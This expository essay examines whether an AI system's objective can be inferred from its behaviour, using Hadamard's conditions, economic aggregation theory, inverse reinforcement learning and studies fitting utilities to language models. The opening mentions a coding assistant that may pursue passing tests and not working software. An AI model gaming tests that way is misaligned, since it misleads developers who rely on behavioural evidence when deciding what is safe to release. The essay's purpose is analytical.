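# Ill-posedness in inferring an AI system's values from its behaviour: Hadamard's test and its limits

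## Hadamard's three conditions and how an agent's objective is modelled

An inverse problem is the task of working back from data to their hidden cause. Doctors face one when they pass small currents through a patient's chest, measure the voltages at the skin and try to reconstruct what lies inside. Inferring an AI system's values from its behaviour has the same form. An observer watches what the system does, in tests or in ordinary use, and infers its objective, meaning whatever the observer models the system's choices as pursuing. Developers rely on such inferences when they decide that a system is safe to release, so it matters whether the inferences are secure. If a coding assistant makes every failing test pass, its objective may be working software or only passing tests, and the record of passes fits both. Economists face a related difficulty when they infer people's preferences from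 national totals.

The standard test for inverse problems is named after the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard (1865–1963). A problem is well-posed if a solution exists, is unique, and changes continuously with the data. Otherwise it is ill-posed. Hadamard was thinking of physics, and applying his test to an AI system first requires a mathematical model of what it means to have an objective.

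### Working forwards and working back

A forward map is the rule that takes a hidden cause to the data it would produce. Maclaren and Nicholson (2019), in *What can be estimated?*, define it for statistics as the function that assigns each candidate model a probability distribution over possible observations. The inverse problem is to infer the cause from the data. Which problem is called the inverse is partly convention, since people usually call the one they studied first "direct", as Almasy points out in *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2009). But the two problems also tend to differ in difficulty, and many well-posed direct problems in science have ill-posed inverses.

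Recovering a signal from its blurred version is a simple example of an ill-posed problem. A mass spectrometer blurs the true spectrum of masses in a sample, and computing the blurred signal from the true one is routine. But Mohammad-Djafari's *Bayesian inference for inverse problems* plots three different input signals whose blurred outputs are practically indistinguishable, so matching the data isn't enough to identify the right input.

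To state the conditions exactly, write F for the forward map, X for the set of admissible causes and Y for the set of possible data. The definition in *Notes on unique continuation properties for Partial Differential Equations* (2023) then comes to this:

- Existence: for every y in Y, at least one x in X satisfies F(x) = y.
- Uniqueness: if F(x₁) = F(x₂), then x₁ = x₂.
- Stability: where uniqueness holds, the map that takes each producible y back to its x is continuous. For any tolerance ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that producible data within δ of y lead back to a cause within ε of x.

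Statisticians call the uniqueness condition identifiability. It requires the forward map F to send different causes to different data, though authors sometimes state it the wrong way round. *Toward Well-Posed Problems in the Social Sciences* (Li, 2026) requires instead that the inverse rule never send two different data sets to the same cause. An inverse rule can meet that requirement even when F sends two causes to the same data, in which case an observer can't tell which cause produced the data.

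Hadamard's original definition of a well-set problem included only two of the three conditions now named after him. He worked on partial differential equations, which describe how a quantity such as temperature varies over space and time. Such an equation has many solutions, and he asked what additional information, given at a boundary or a starting moment, would single one out. In 1902 he called a problem well set if it was "possible et déterminé", meaning that a solution exists and is unique. Continuity came later, in an argument about applications. In his 1911 lectures, published as *Four Lectures on Mathematics* (Hadamard, 1915), he wrote that a calculation whose results are "utterly changed by an infinitesimal error" at the start can have no meaning in practice. According to Mandelbrojt and Schwartz in *Jacques Hadamard (1865-1963)*, his reason was that nobody ever knows physical data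 completely, so nobody actually knows a solution that varies wildly with them.

They also present continuity as part of what he meant by "well-posed". But in his last textbook, Hadamard credits David Hilbert and Richard Courant with adding this third condition to the definition, and says that they were right to do so. Maz'ya and Shaposhnikova (2008) quote the passage in *Жак Адамар*, the Russian edition of their biography. The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Hadamard, Jacques* (2008) traces his own concern with continuity back to an 1898 paper on geodesics, the straightest possible paths on a curved surface. On the surfaces he studied, the slightest change in a path's starting direction could send it off to infinity along any of several branches.

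### One pair of equations

Two equations in two unknowns are enough to show most of what can go wrong:

x + y = 2

x + 1.001y = 2.001

The pair (x, y) represents the hidden cause, and the two numbers on the right are the data. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves 0.001y = 0.001, so the only solution is x = 1 and y = 1. If the last number should have been 2.002, the same subtraction gives y = 2 and x = 0. A 0.05% change in one measurement therefore doubles y and reduces x to zero.

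This system nevertheless passes Hadamard's test. It has a solution for any two numbers on the right-hand side, the solution is unique, and it depends continuously on those numbers. If neither measurement is off by more than δ, neither unknown is off by more than 2,001δ. Measuring to within about 0.00005 therefore gives x and y to within 0.1, though an instrument that accurate may not exist.

The usual gauge of this trouble is the condition number, the largest factor by which a relative error in the data can grow on its way to the solution. For a system with coefficient matrix A, right-hand side b and solution x, Li derives the bound

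‖δx‖ / ‖x‖ ≤ κ · ‖δb‖ / ‖b‖, with κ = ‖A‖ · ‖A⁻¹‖,

where δb is the error in the data, δx the resulting error in the solution, and the double bars measure size. If size means the largest entry of a vector, then ‖A‖ is 2.001 and ‖A⁻¹‖ is 2,001 in the example, which makes κ about 4,000. The slip from 2.001 to 2.002 used up half of that. Errors of equal size and opposite sign in the two measurements would use all of it.

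A problem like this is ill-conditioned. Its solution depends continuously on the data, but the problem amplifies errors in the data so much that the solution is useless at the accuracy available. Li counts ill-conditioning as a practical form of ill-posedness and gives the example of statistical models whose explanatory variables nearly duplicate one another. It is better to keep the two terms separate, because continuity either holds or fails, whereas conditioning is a matter of degree. Whether a condition number of 4,000 is tolerable depends on how accurate the measurements are.

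If 1.001 becomes 1, the two left-hand sides are identical. With 2 and 2.001 on the right, the equations then contradict each other and have no solution. With 2 and 2 on the right, every pair that sums to 2 is a solution. Hadamard used this behaviour of linear equations to explain what he meant by a "correctly set" problem. When there are as many equations as unknowns, a linear system has a solution for all data exactly when its solutions are unique. If it has no solution for some data, it has more than one solution for any data that allow one.

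Nobody can recover x from the indeterminate version, but x + y is 2 in every solution, so an observer who needs only the sum has no uniqueness problem. Under Maclaren and Nicholson's definition, a feature q of the cause is identifiable if F(x₁) = F(x₂) always implies q(x₁) = q(x₂). Similarly, uniqueness for objectives means that no two objectives that count as different produce the same behaviour, so someone has to say which differences count.

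What a finite system of linear equations with a unique solution cannot show is true discontinuity, because its amplification always has a ceiling. Hadamard's best-known example, which he presented in Zurich in 1917, has none. It concerns Laplace's equation,

∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y² = 0,

which describes, among other things, the steady temperature u of a flat plate. Suppose that along the line x = 0 the temperature is zero and its slope in the x direction is a faint ripple, (1/n) sin(ny), for some whole number n. The solution is

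u = (1/n²) sin(ny) sinh(nx),

and sinh(nx) grows exponentially. With n = 10 the ripple in the data has height 0.1, while at a distance of 1 from the line the solution reaches about 110. With n = 20 the data shrink to 0.05 and the solution passes 600,000. Data of exactly zero give a solution of exactly zero. So no accuracy of measurement is good enough, since a ripple too faint for the instrument can always hide an arbitrarily large effect.

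Mandelbrojt and Schwartz mention a theorem of Stefan Banach by which, in most cases, existence and uniqueness already imply continuity, the third condition. The theorem does not apply to Hadamard's example, because the problem there has no solution for most data that no power series can represent. Maz'ya and Shaposhnikova reply that the coefficients may be wrong as well as the right-hand sides, and that Banach's theorem does not cover errors in the coefficients. In the two equations, changing the coefficient 1.001 to 1.002 and nothing else moves the solution from (1, 1) to (1.5, 0.5). Maz'ya and Shaposhnikova also think the third condition is especially desirable for nonlinear problems. Both points apply to inference about agents, where the forward map is nonlinear and the observer has to guess part of it.

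### A model of an agent

The usual formal model of an agent comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward. It has a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. The agent's objective is modelled by a reward function R, which assigns a number R(s, a) to taking action a in state s. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much future rewards count. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, so a stream of rewards R₀, R₁, R₂, … has the total value R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + ….

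Behaviour enters as a policy π, which gives the probability π(a | s) that the agent takes action a in state s. A reward function does not yield a policy by itself. The link between them is the behavioural model, the assumed rule by which an agent's reward function gives rise to its policy. In the simplest one the agent always takes the action with the highest value Q(s, a), meaning the expected discounted total from taking a in s and acting as well as possible from then on. Neither people nor trained systems are that reliable, so researchers often assume a Boltzmann-rational agent instead, one that chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value:

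π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Z(s)

Here Z(s) is the sum of exp(βQ(s, b)) over every action b open to the agent in s, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β sets how strongly the agent favours actions with higher Q. At β = 0 it picks at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always picking the best action. The formula is named after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who used the same form for the energies of molecules.

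An agent's choices depend on its behavioural model and discount factor as well as its reward function. Suppose an agent can collect a reward of 0.5 now or a reward of 1 after ten steps, with no other rewards available. With β = 5 and γ = 0.99, waiting is worth 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, and the agent waits with probability 0.88. If γ is 0.9 and the reward function stays the same, waiting is worth 0.35 and the probability falls to 0.32. An observer who sees the agent with γ = 0.9 repeatedly take the immediate reward may conclude that it cares little for the larger one, when it values the larger one twice as highly but discounts steeply.

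The forward map therefore takes R to π only after someone has fixed the environment, discount factor, behavioural model and β. Inferring a reward function from a policy is called inverse reinforcement learning. In practice the observer has only a finite record of actions, not the policy itself. An agent that waits with probability 0.88 will typically wait between 82 and 94 times in a hundred trials, so the data contain error even when the observer has recorded every action correctly.

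Hadamard's conditions apply to this map only once the observer has chosen a space of admissible objectives, a space of data and a distance on each. Maclaren and Nicholson call the three conditions "semi-formal" for this reason. These choices can change whether a problem is well-posed. If the observer admits only causes with x = y, the indeterminate system with 2 and 2 on the right has exactly one solution, (1, 1), while the original system with 2.002 on the right has none, because its solution, (0, 2), is excluded. Almasy notes that one can often force existence by enlarging the set of admissible solutions and uniqueness by reducing it. Stability is harder to restore. It requires either changing the distances, which measurement errors often prevent, or adding outside assumptions about the solution, which is called regularisation.

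For an agent, the admissible objectives might be all reward functions on states and actions, only functions of the state, or only weighted sums of a few named features. The data might be the whole policy, the actions in the situations a test covered, or an average score. There are also different ways to measure distance. Two reward functions can be far apart as lists of numbers and still rank every policy the same way. Two policies can be close or distant depending on whether one takes the largest difference in any action's probability or averages the differences over the states the agent usually visits. On the averaged measure, a system that behaves badly only in rare emergencies is very close to one that always behaves well.

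## Inferring individual preferences from economic aggregates

Economists often know how much a market sold, and at what price, without knowing who bought what. Such a total is an aggregate, a sum or average over many agents that doesn't record what each one did. The forward map uses each consumer's preferences and income to determine what that consumer buys at given prices, then adds up the purchases to get market demand. To infer preferences from market demand, an economist has to recover the individual purchases from the total as well as interpret them.

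### Supply and demand

Suppose 6 units of wheat are sold at a price of 4. In equilibrium, this point lies on both the demand curve, which gives the quantity q that buyers want at each price p, and the supply curve, which gives the quantity that sellers offer. Demand of q = 10 − p and supply of q = 2 + p meet at this point. So do demand of q = 14 − 2p and supply of q = 4 + 0.5p, although buyers in this second case respond twice as strongly to price. The solution is therefore not unique, and recording more days of trading doesn't make it unique, because a new point could come from a shift in either curve or both.

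An event that shifts only one curve can help identify the other. If a drought cuts supply without changing what buyers want, and the market moves to a price of 5 and a quantity of 5, then the old and new points lie on the same demand curve. If that curve is a straight line, its slope is −1. Economists call a variable used this way, such as rainfall, an instrument. Here it identifies demand only if the drought had no effect on the buyers, and it leaves the slope of supply unknown.

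A market with no instrument is one of the examples in Li's proposal to use Hadamard's conditions as a check on social science. He calls them "epistemic guardrails" and pairs them with practices such as naming in advance the observations that would refute a theory, or rerunning an analysis under other defensible choices. His market consists of two equations:

q + β₁p + γ₁z = u₁ (demand)

q + β₂p + γ₂z = u₂ (supply)

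Here z is consumer income, and u₁ and u₂ are disturbances that average zero at every level of income. The data show how much the average quantity and price change per unit of income, a and b respectively. Substituting these into the demand equation gives a + β₁b + γ₁ = 0. Any value of β₁ satisfies this, provided γ₁ = −a − β₁b, and the same holds for the supply equation.

Li classifies this as non-existence, although he says in the same passage that an "infinite continuum" of parameter values would produce the data. By his own definition, existence fails when the model cannot produce the data. Here it can, so the problem is non-uniqueness, the label he correctly uses elsewhere in the paper for linear systems with infinitely many solutions.

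He does give a real example of a failure of existence, from psychology. When researchers explain the answers to a questionnaire by a few hidden traits plus random error, the best fit sometimes requires an error with negative variance. A variance cannot be negative, so no admissible version of the model reproduces the data. The two failures call for different remedies, because a negative variance is a reason to doubt the model or the questionnaire, whereas the supply and demand model may be correct and still need an instrument.

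Li also argues that social science is "natively ill-posed" because society has no constraint like the conservation of energy. But his physical examples, heat flow in a rod and short-range weather forecasting, predict effects from causes, while his social examples infer causes from effects. Physical laws do not make such backward problems well-posed, as Hadamard's own example of instability, Laplace's equation, shows.

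### What market demand reveals about consumers

Suppose the economic record is as rich as it could be, and gives the total quantity of every good bought at every set of prices. Consumer theory puts strong restrictions on one person's demand through the Slutsky matrix, a table of how purchases of each good respond to each price after compensation for the change in purchasing power. If the person maximises utility, the matrix has to be symmetric, and compensated demand for a good can't rise with its own price.

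In 1973 Hugo Sonnenschein asked how much of this structure carries over to total demand. Chiappori and Ekeland (2011), in *New Developments in Aggregation Economics*, recount the answers, starting with an economy in which people trade goods they own. Each person's excess demand is what they want minus what they have. Total excess demand has to be continuous, it can't change when all prices double, and its value at market prices has to be zero (Walras's law), since people pay for what they buy with what they sell. Rolf Mantel proved in 1974 that any smooth function with these properties is the total excess demand of some economy with twice as many consumers as goods, at least over a bounded range of prices that excludes prices near zero. Gérard Debreu reduced the number to one consumer per good in the same year.

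The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu result shows that nearly any total excess demand fits some set of utility-maximising consumers. A solution therefore almost always exists, so the total is no evidence that consumers maximise anything. The solution is also not unique. Chiappori and Ekeland later proved that one can fix in advance how each consumer's well-being depends on prices, provided the consumers are varied enough, and still produce any total. An observer who knew total excess demand at every price might still not know who loses when bread becomes more expensive.

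The number of consumers matters for a geometric reason. Write V for a consumer's indirect utility, the highest utility that the consumer can reach at given prices. The consumer's demand then points in the direction in which a price rise would reduce V fastest, and market demand X is a weighted sum of such directions:

X(p) = −(1/α₁)∇V₁(p) − … − (1/αₙ)∇Vₙ(p),

where ∇ takes the slope with respect to each price and αᵢ is the value of an extra unit of money to consumer i. With ten goods, X has ten components. Three consumers supply only three directions at each set of prices, while ten can supply enough to reach any X. This counting is not a proof, because the directions at neighbouring prices have to fit together into a single V for each consumer.

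Splitting market demand into individual demands proved difficult when consumers have fixed money incomes rather than goods to trade. A consumer's excess demand can be multiplied by any factor and still have zero value, which gave Mantel and Debreu room to adjust it. Demand can't be rescaled this way when spending must equal a fixed income, and the problem stayed open for about 25 years. Chiappori and Ekeland (1999), in *Aggregation and Market Demand*, solved it with a theorem from differential geometry. If there are at least as many consumers as goods, any market demand that satisfies Walras's law and has a power series is, near any given set of prices, the sum of utility-maximising demands. If the analyst may also choose how incomes vary with prices, half as many consumers are enough. The result is only local. Sonnenschein had already found a function that can't be split into individual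 demands over all prices at once, because consumers can't buy negative amounts.

The same paper proves that the split can vary continuously with market demand, so an analyst can assign similar sets of consumers to similar totals. This falls short of Hadamard's stability because the real consumers may be quite unlike the assigned ones in both cases.

Total demand carries more information about individual preferences when the group is small. Ekeland and Djitté (2006), in *An inverse problem in the economic theory of demand*, worked out which functions can be market demand when there are fewer consumers than goods. For a household of H people who make efficient joint decisions, Chiappori and Ekeland give a testable condition that the difference between the Slutsky matrix and its transpose must have rank at most 2(H − 1). This limit is 0 for a single person, which means the Slutsky matrix must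 be symmetric, and 2 for a couple. Tests on household data rejected symmetry for families but not for people living alone, and did not reject the weaker condition for couples.

Restricting preferences also limits the possibilities. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, assume homothetic preferences, under which the share of income a person spends on each good doesn't depend on how rich they are. Even with this restriction, market demand doesn't uniquely determine individual preferences. For example, in one population everyone spends a third of their income on good A and the rest on good B. In another, people with a third of total income buy only A and everyone else buys only B. Market demand is the same in both populations at all prices.

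The difference between the two populations affects policy. If the price of A halves, each person in the mixed-spending population gains as much as from a 26% rise in income (2^(1/3) is about 1.26). In the specialised population, the A-buyers gain as much as from a doubling of their income and the B-buyers gain nothing, so the total gain is 33% of the population's income. Under homothetic preferences, every population with this market demand gains between 26% and 33%. The 26% figure is also the gain of the representative consumer, an imaginary buyer whose demand equals the market's. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev show that this standard shortcut always gives the lowest estimate of the population's gain.

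Without the homothetic assumption, a reform can raise the representative consumer's utility while making every actual consumer worse off, and Chiappori and Ekeland cite examples of this. They also describe work by Werner Hildenbrand showing that if everyone has the same preferences and fewer people are found at each higher income level, market demand and prices move in opposite directions even when some individuals buy more of a good as its price rises. Market demand that follows this pattern is therefore weak evidence that each individual's demand does.

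Narrower assumptions restore uniqueness. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev prove that if there are two goods and each consumer uses them in their own fixed proportions, market demand determines how those proportions vary across the population. However, their formula requires the demand function's values at complex-valued prices. Extending the function from real prices to complex ones is unstable in the same way as Hadamard's example, because tiny errors at real prices can become enormous at complex ones.

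### How averaging hides differences

A simpler market shows where the instability comes from. Each person buys a product with probability 1/(1 + e^(p − v)), where p is its price and v is the value the person puts on it. In a uniform population, everyone has v = 0. In a split population, half have v = 0.5 and half have v = −0.5. At a price of 1, the product's market share in the uniform population is 26.9%. In the split population, the two halves buy with probabilities of 37.8% and 18.2%, so the market share is 28.0%. Although one half of the split population is about twice as likely to buy as the other, the two populations' market shares differ by only 1.1 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of 1.4 points in a random sample of 1,000 people.

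Choosing another price hardly helps. Both shares are exactly 50% at a price of 0, and the gap is no more than about 1.2 points at any price. With a sample of 6,500, the gap at a price of 1 would be two standard errors, but an observer could use it to tell the two candidates apart only if they already knew there were no others. For example, a population in which everyone has v = 0.055 also has a share of 28.0% at that price.

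The gap is small because the two halves of the split population lie on opposite sides of v = 0, so their effects on the share nearly cancel. A small difference remains because the purchase curve bends. This difference is roughly half the variance of v times the curve's second derivative, or 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.091, which gives the 1.1 points.

Finer differences cancel more completely. Take a population with a broad spread of values and add a ripple of height h to its density, h·cos(kv), so that some values become slightly more common and those in between slightly rarer. Averaging over the purchase curve turns this into a ripple in the market share of height

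hπ / sinh(πk).

For k = 1 that is 0.27h, for k = 2 it is 0.012h and for k = 3 it is 0.0005h. An observer working back has to divide by these factors, which magnifies sampling errors too. The magnification grows without limit with k, as in Hadamard's example, where the same function sinh appears. The inverse is therefore discontinuous if the observer admits every distribution of v and measures distance by the height of the density.

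Whether the inverse is continuous depends on how we measure distance between distributions. If two distributions count as close whenever small changes in people's values would turn one into the other, fine ripples are negligible. Under this weaker distance, the inverse is continuous when v lies in a known range and shares are known at all prices, though it is still poorly conditioned.

Economists face the general version of this problem when products have several features and people weigh them differently. In *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models*, Gautier and Kitamura (2009) suppose that a person with weights β accepts an offer with features x when the weighted sum x·β is at least zero. The data are the proportion of people who accept each offer. Someone with weights −β accepts what someone with weights β refuses, so a population split equally between the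 two accepts every offer at a rate of 50%, whatever β is. To restore uniqueness, Gautier and Kitamura assume that offers vary without limit and that everyone's weights lie on one side of some dividing plane, as they do if nobody likes paying more.

They prove that the inverse is discontinuous even with both assumptions, and they liken the problem to removing the blur from a signal. They regularise it by leaving out detail finer than a cutoff, which becomes finer as the sample grows.

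The inverse in this model is discontinuous, not merely ill-conditioned. Li does not consistently separate the two. He proves that a linear system with an invertible matrix is stable in Hadamard's sense, however large its condition number, but later equates a large condition number with a lack of continuity. His example is a psychology experiment in which two ways of cleaning the data lead to opposite conclusions. But a choice such as whether to take logarithms is discrete, so it offers no sequence of ever smaller changes on which to test continuity. Any rule for declaring an effect when a p-value falls below 0.05 is also discontinuous at that threshold, even if the underlying estimate is well-conditioned.

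### What aggregates can identify

With the right assumptions, economists can recover preferences from totals. In the most routine case, they estimate only the average value that people put on each product. *Demand inversion via optimal transport* (Galichon, 2026) sets out the conditions. The analyst must know the distribution of individual tastes around the average, and that distribution must be smooth and have no gaps. Once the analyst fixes the value of one option, such as buying nothing, at zero, exactly one set of averages matches the market shares.

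In the logistic market the formula is v = p + ln(s/(1 − s)), where s is the share. A sampling error of 1.4 percentage points shifts the estimate by only about 0.07. For the split population, the formula gives 0.055, close to the true average of 0. This estimate doesn't show that the population is split, because the analyst has assumed there is no split.

Recovering the whole distribution of tastes takes more varied data. *Nonparametric Identification of Random Coefficients in Endogenous and Heterogeneous Aggregate Demand Models* (2022) proves that market shares can identify this distribution if the analyst has instruments, each person's utility is a weighted sum of product features, and those features vary enough across markets. Identification fails if the features take only discrete values, such as two doors or four.

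Racetracks provide this sort of variation. In parimutuel betting, the winners share the whole pool after the track takes its cut, so the odds on a horse reveal what fraction of the money it attracted. If the track keeps 20% and a horse has drawn 40% of the bets, a winning dollar pays 0.8/0.4, or two dollars. Chiappori, Salanié and colleagues (2019), in *From Aggregate Betting Data to Individual Risk Preferences*, used such odds to infer how bettors' attitudes to risk vary, without seeing a single person's bets. Their method needs four assumptions:

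- Bettors judge a horse only by its own odds and chance of winning.
- Everyone stakes the same amount in every race.
- Decisions rest on the true chances, though bettors may weight these in a distorted way.
- Bettors differ along one dimension only, and anyone with more taste for long shots than a person who prefers the riskier of two horses prefers it too.

The last assumption, called single crossing, lets the economist order bettors from cautious to bold. If the favourite draws 40% of the money and the second favourite 25%, the bettor at the 40th percentile is indifferent between those two horses, and the bettor at the 65th is indifferent between the second and third favourites. Each race reveals one trade-off between odds and probability for a few known positions in this order. We can infer the rest from many races, provided that the crowd has the same mix of preferences every time. For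 this reason Chiappori and colleagues used only weekday races at urban tracks, which left more than 25,000 races.

Expected utility, the standard theory of choice under risk, fitted the data very poorly. Models in which bettors distort probabilities fitted much better. But the restrictions that follow from single crossing failed for about half the sample, and the economists doubt that one dimension is enough to capture how bettors' preferences differ. The identification theorem is sound, but this failure weakens the case for applying it to these bettors.

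Individual data can also give testable content to the theory that the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu result seemed to leave with none. The result concerns excess demand at arbitrary prices, which nobody observes because markets settle at prices where it is zero. Economists can observe how those prices change when people's endowments change. According to Chiappori and Ekeland, the theory places strong testable restrictions on this relationship, and when they hold, economists can generally recover individual preferences from it. This requires knowing each person's endowment. If only the total endowment is observable, the theory is again untestable.

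The same questions arise for populations that move over time, which mean-field games model as very many similar agents, each choosing its best response to the behaviour of the crowd. *Inverse Problems for Costs and Controls in LQG MFGs* (Lambrecht and Laurière, 2026) considers an observer who sees only the mean and covariance of the agents' positions. If the agents' efforts had twice the effect but cost four times as much, the agents would move in exactly the same way, so the observer can't separate ability from preference. The paper therefore assumes that the observer knows how effort affects movement. Even then, doubling every cost leaves the movement unchanged. Given enough independent equations, the observer can recover how the agents steer from the recorded starting positions. Predicting how they would steer from other starting positions requires more knowledge of their costs, and the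 proposed algorithm finds one set of costs that fits the observations, but these need not be the true ones.

Stronger results exist for observers with better data. Liu, Lo and Zhang (2025), in *Inverse Problems for Mean Field Games*, prove that measurements of the game's solution for every small starting population can determine the cost functions uniquely. Their proofs assume that costs vary smoothly with population density and vanish where the density is zero. To show why the second assumption matters, they construct two games with different running costs in which an agent's lowest expected cost at the start is always zero. Agents drift twice as fast in one game as in the other, but an observer who measures only those starting costs can't tell the games apart. Lambrecht and Laurière object that direct access to agents' expected costs, which much of the earlier work assumed, is unrealistic.

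An economist who can't defend any of these assumptions can still compute bounds. Suppose that 90% of households buy a product and 30% of households are poor. Of every 100 households, 10 don't buy, so at least 20 of the 30 poor ones do, and the purchase rate among the poor is between 67% and 100%. These bounds assume only that the totals are right. If the economist can also assume that poor households buy no more often than others, the upper bound falls to 90%. If only half of all households bought the product, the totals alone would allow any rate from 0 to 100%.

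## Existence: whether any single objective fits the behaviour

A complete record of an agent's choices may be no evidence that the agent maximises anything, because if the observer allows enough candidate objectives, one of them will fit whatever the agent does. Hadamard's existence condition is then met trivially. A good fit is evidence about the agent when the observer restricts the candidates enough that the agent's behaviour could have fitted none of them.

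### When some objective always fits

Suppose the agent always takes an action with the highest value Q(s, a), and the observer allows any reward function. A constant reward then fits any behaviour. If every action earns c, every policy has the same value, c/(1 − γ), so every policy is optimal. A coding assistant maximises this reward whether it deletes its user's files or leaves them alone.

Excluding constant rewards makes little difference. If the agent always takes the same action in the same state, a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for any other merely restates its behaviour as an objective. The agent receives 1 at every step and would receive less reward by departing from its policy, so that policy is the only optimal one.

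A constant reward does not fit a Boltzmann-rational agent unless the agent acts at random. But if the agent gives every action some positive probability, the observer can set Q(s, a) = ln π(a | s)/β and work back to a reward:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max Q(s′, b)]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions b available in s′, and E averages over the possible next states. Putting this Q into the Boltzmann formula gives exactly π. One such reward function is enough to establish existence, though others fit equally well.

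With a language model, the observer doesn't have to do this calculation, because the model itself computes a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The probability that it picks a token rises exponentially with that token's logit. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this is the standard economic model of noisy choice, with the logits as utilities. So a utility function exists for any one prompt, whatever the model answers. Its ranking of the options in that prompt can't contain a contradiction, because each option has a single number. Contradictions can arise only across prompts, when the same option appears beside different alternatives.

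Existence becomes a real constraint when the same number has to explain behaviour in several situations. For instance, if rewards depend only on the state, a Boltzmann-rational agent must press two buttons with identical effects equally often, so an 80/20 split would rule out every such reward. Studies of language models usually look for a stable utility over outcomes, which gives each outcome one value regardless of the alternative, the wording of the question or the order of the options.

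### Afriat's test and the three-way cycle

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat worked out exactly when a shopper's purchases fit a stable utility. The data are the prices and the shopper's purchases on each of several occasions. Since a constant utility would fit any purchases, Afriat admitted only utilities that rise when the shopper gets more.

The test compares each bundle the shopper bought with the others they could have afforded that day. If another bundle cost the same or less, the one bought must be at least as good. If the other cost less, the one bought must be better, because the shopper could have had the cheaper one and something extra. The purchases fit a utility function exactly when no chain of these comparisons that includes a "better" leads from a bundle back to itself.

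Suppose bread costs 1 and cheese costs 2, and the shopper spends 10 on 2 loaves and 4 cheeses. Later the prices are reversed, and the shopper spends 10 on 4 loaves and 2 cheeses. On each occasion the other bundle would have cost only 8. Each bundle must therefore be better than the other, which is impossible. Afriat's theorem expresses the same test as a set of inequalities. The data pass if there are utilities Uₜ and positive numbers λₜ, the value of an extra unit of money on occasion t, such that for every pair of occasions

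Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ),

where pₜ lists the prices, xₜ is the bundle bought, and the dot means multiplying each quantity by its price and adding up. For this shopper the inequalities are U₁ ≤ U₂ − 2λ₂ and U₂ ≤ U₁ − 2λ₁. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which no positive λs can satisfy.

Passing the test may mean little. A shopper whose income grows while prices stay fixed can't fail it, because the bundles they buy later were never affordable earlier.

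When an agent chooses between pairs of options, a utility function can fit a finite set of its strict preferences if and only if they contain no cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. If the observer allows that the agent may be indifferent, a constant utility function fits even cyclic choices.

Language models often give different answers to the same question, so the data are usually probabilities. Suppose a model chooses A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time and C over A 60% of the time. If it is Boltzmann-rational with utilities u, then

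ln(P(A over B) / P(B over A)) = β(u(A) − u(B)),

and likewise for the other two pairs. Adding the three equations makes the right-hand side zero, since every utility appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The left-hand side is 3 × ln(0.6/0.4), or 1.22. No logistic utility can produce these choices, whatever the value of β.

A fitting program would still return a utility. The best-fitting logistic utility gives A, B and C the same value and predicts 50% for each pair, so it is off by ten percentage points on each. Fitted utilities are therefore no evidence that a single objective exists unless we also know how large their errors are. If the percentages came from 20 trials per pair, the standard error of the 1.22 would be about 0.79, and a model that does have a utility could easily produce the cycle by chance. With 100 trials per pair, the standard error falls to 0.35, which makes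 chance an unlikely explanation.

The cycle does have a solution if the observer allows mixtures of objectives. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the same probabilities as an example of choices that fit a mixture of rankings but no single ranking. If the model draws a ranking at random before each choice, with probability 4/15 for each of ABC, BCA and CAB and 1/15 for each of the three reverse rankings, every comparison in the cycle comes out at exactly 60%. But no ranking can satisfy more than two of the three comparisons, so in any mixture their probabilities add up to at most 2. In a cycle at 70% they would add up to 2.1, so no mixture could fit it.

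An observer can keep a single utility by redescribing the outcomes so that "A instead of B" and "A instead of C" count as different outcomes. The three choices then involve six outcomes, none of which appears twice, so a single utility can fit any pattern of choices. But that utility gives no basis for predicting the model's choice between A and a new option D.

### How well utilities fit forced choices

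The best-known evidence that language models have stable utilities comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models on 500 short descriptions of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". Each question asked which of two outcomes the model would prefer. Mazeika and colleagues asked in both orders, combined the answers, and fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome x varies around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x):

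P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fitted utilities predicted choices outside the fitting data, more accurately for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if each choice were a coin toss. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. Valuing gambles this way requires more than a ranking, because it also restricts how far apart the utilities are.

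Even a tiny rate of cycles rules out an exact fit. The 500 outcomes form 20.7 million triples, so a rate of 0.1% would mean about 20,000 cycles. Some of these could be accidents among outcomes the model values almost equally. The results support an approximate utility over these outcomes, and the approximation is good for the largest models.

Buchanan and Foster obtained a similar result in a much narrower setting. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, and had the models answer with a single letter. All twelve preferred portfolios with higher return and lower risk whenever one portfolio was better on both. Consistency across triples ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to a perfect 1.000 for four models. (The text of the paper gives the minimum as 0.957, but its table of results has the lower score.)

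They then fitted a utility with one adjustable number for taste, μ − r(σ² + μ²), where μ is the expected return, σ the standard deviation and r the aversion to risk. After they averaged out the effect of option order, this formula explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in the logit gaps of the seven open-weight models. Because the formula leaves so little room for adjustment, its close fit is better evidence of existence than a good fit with 500 free utilities would be.

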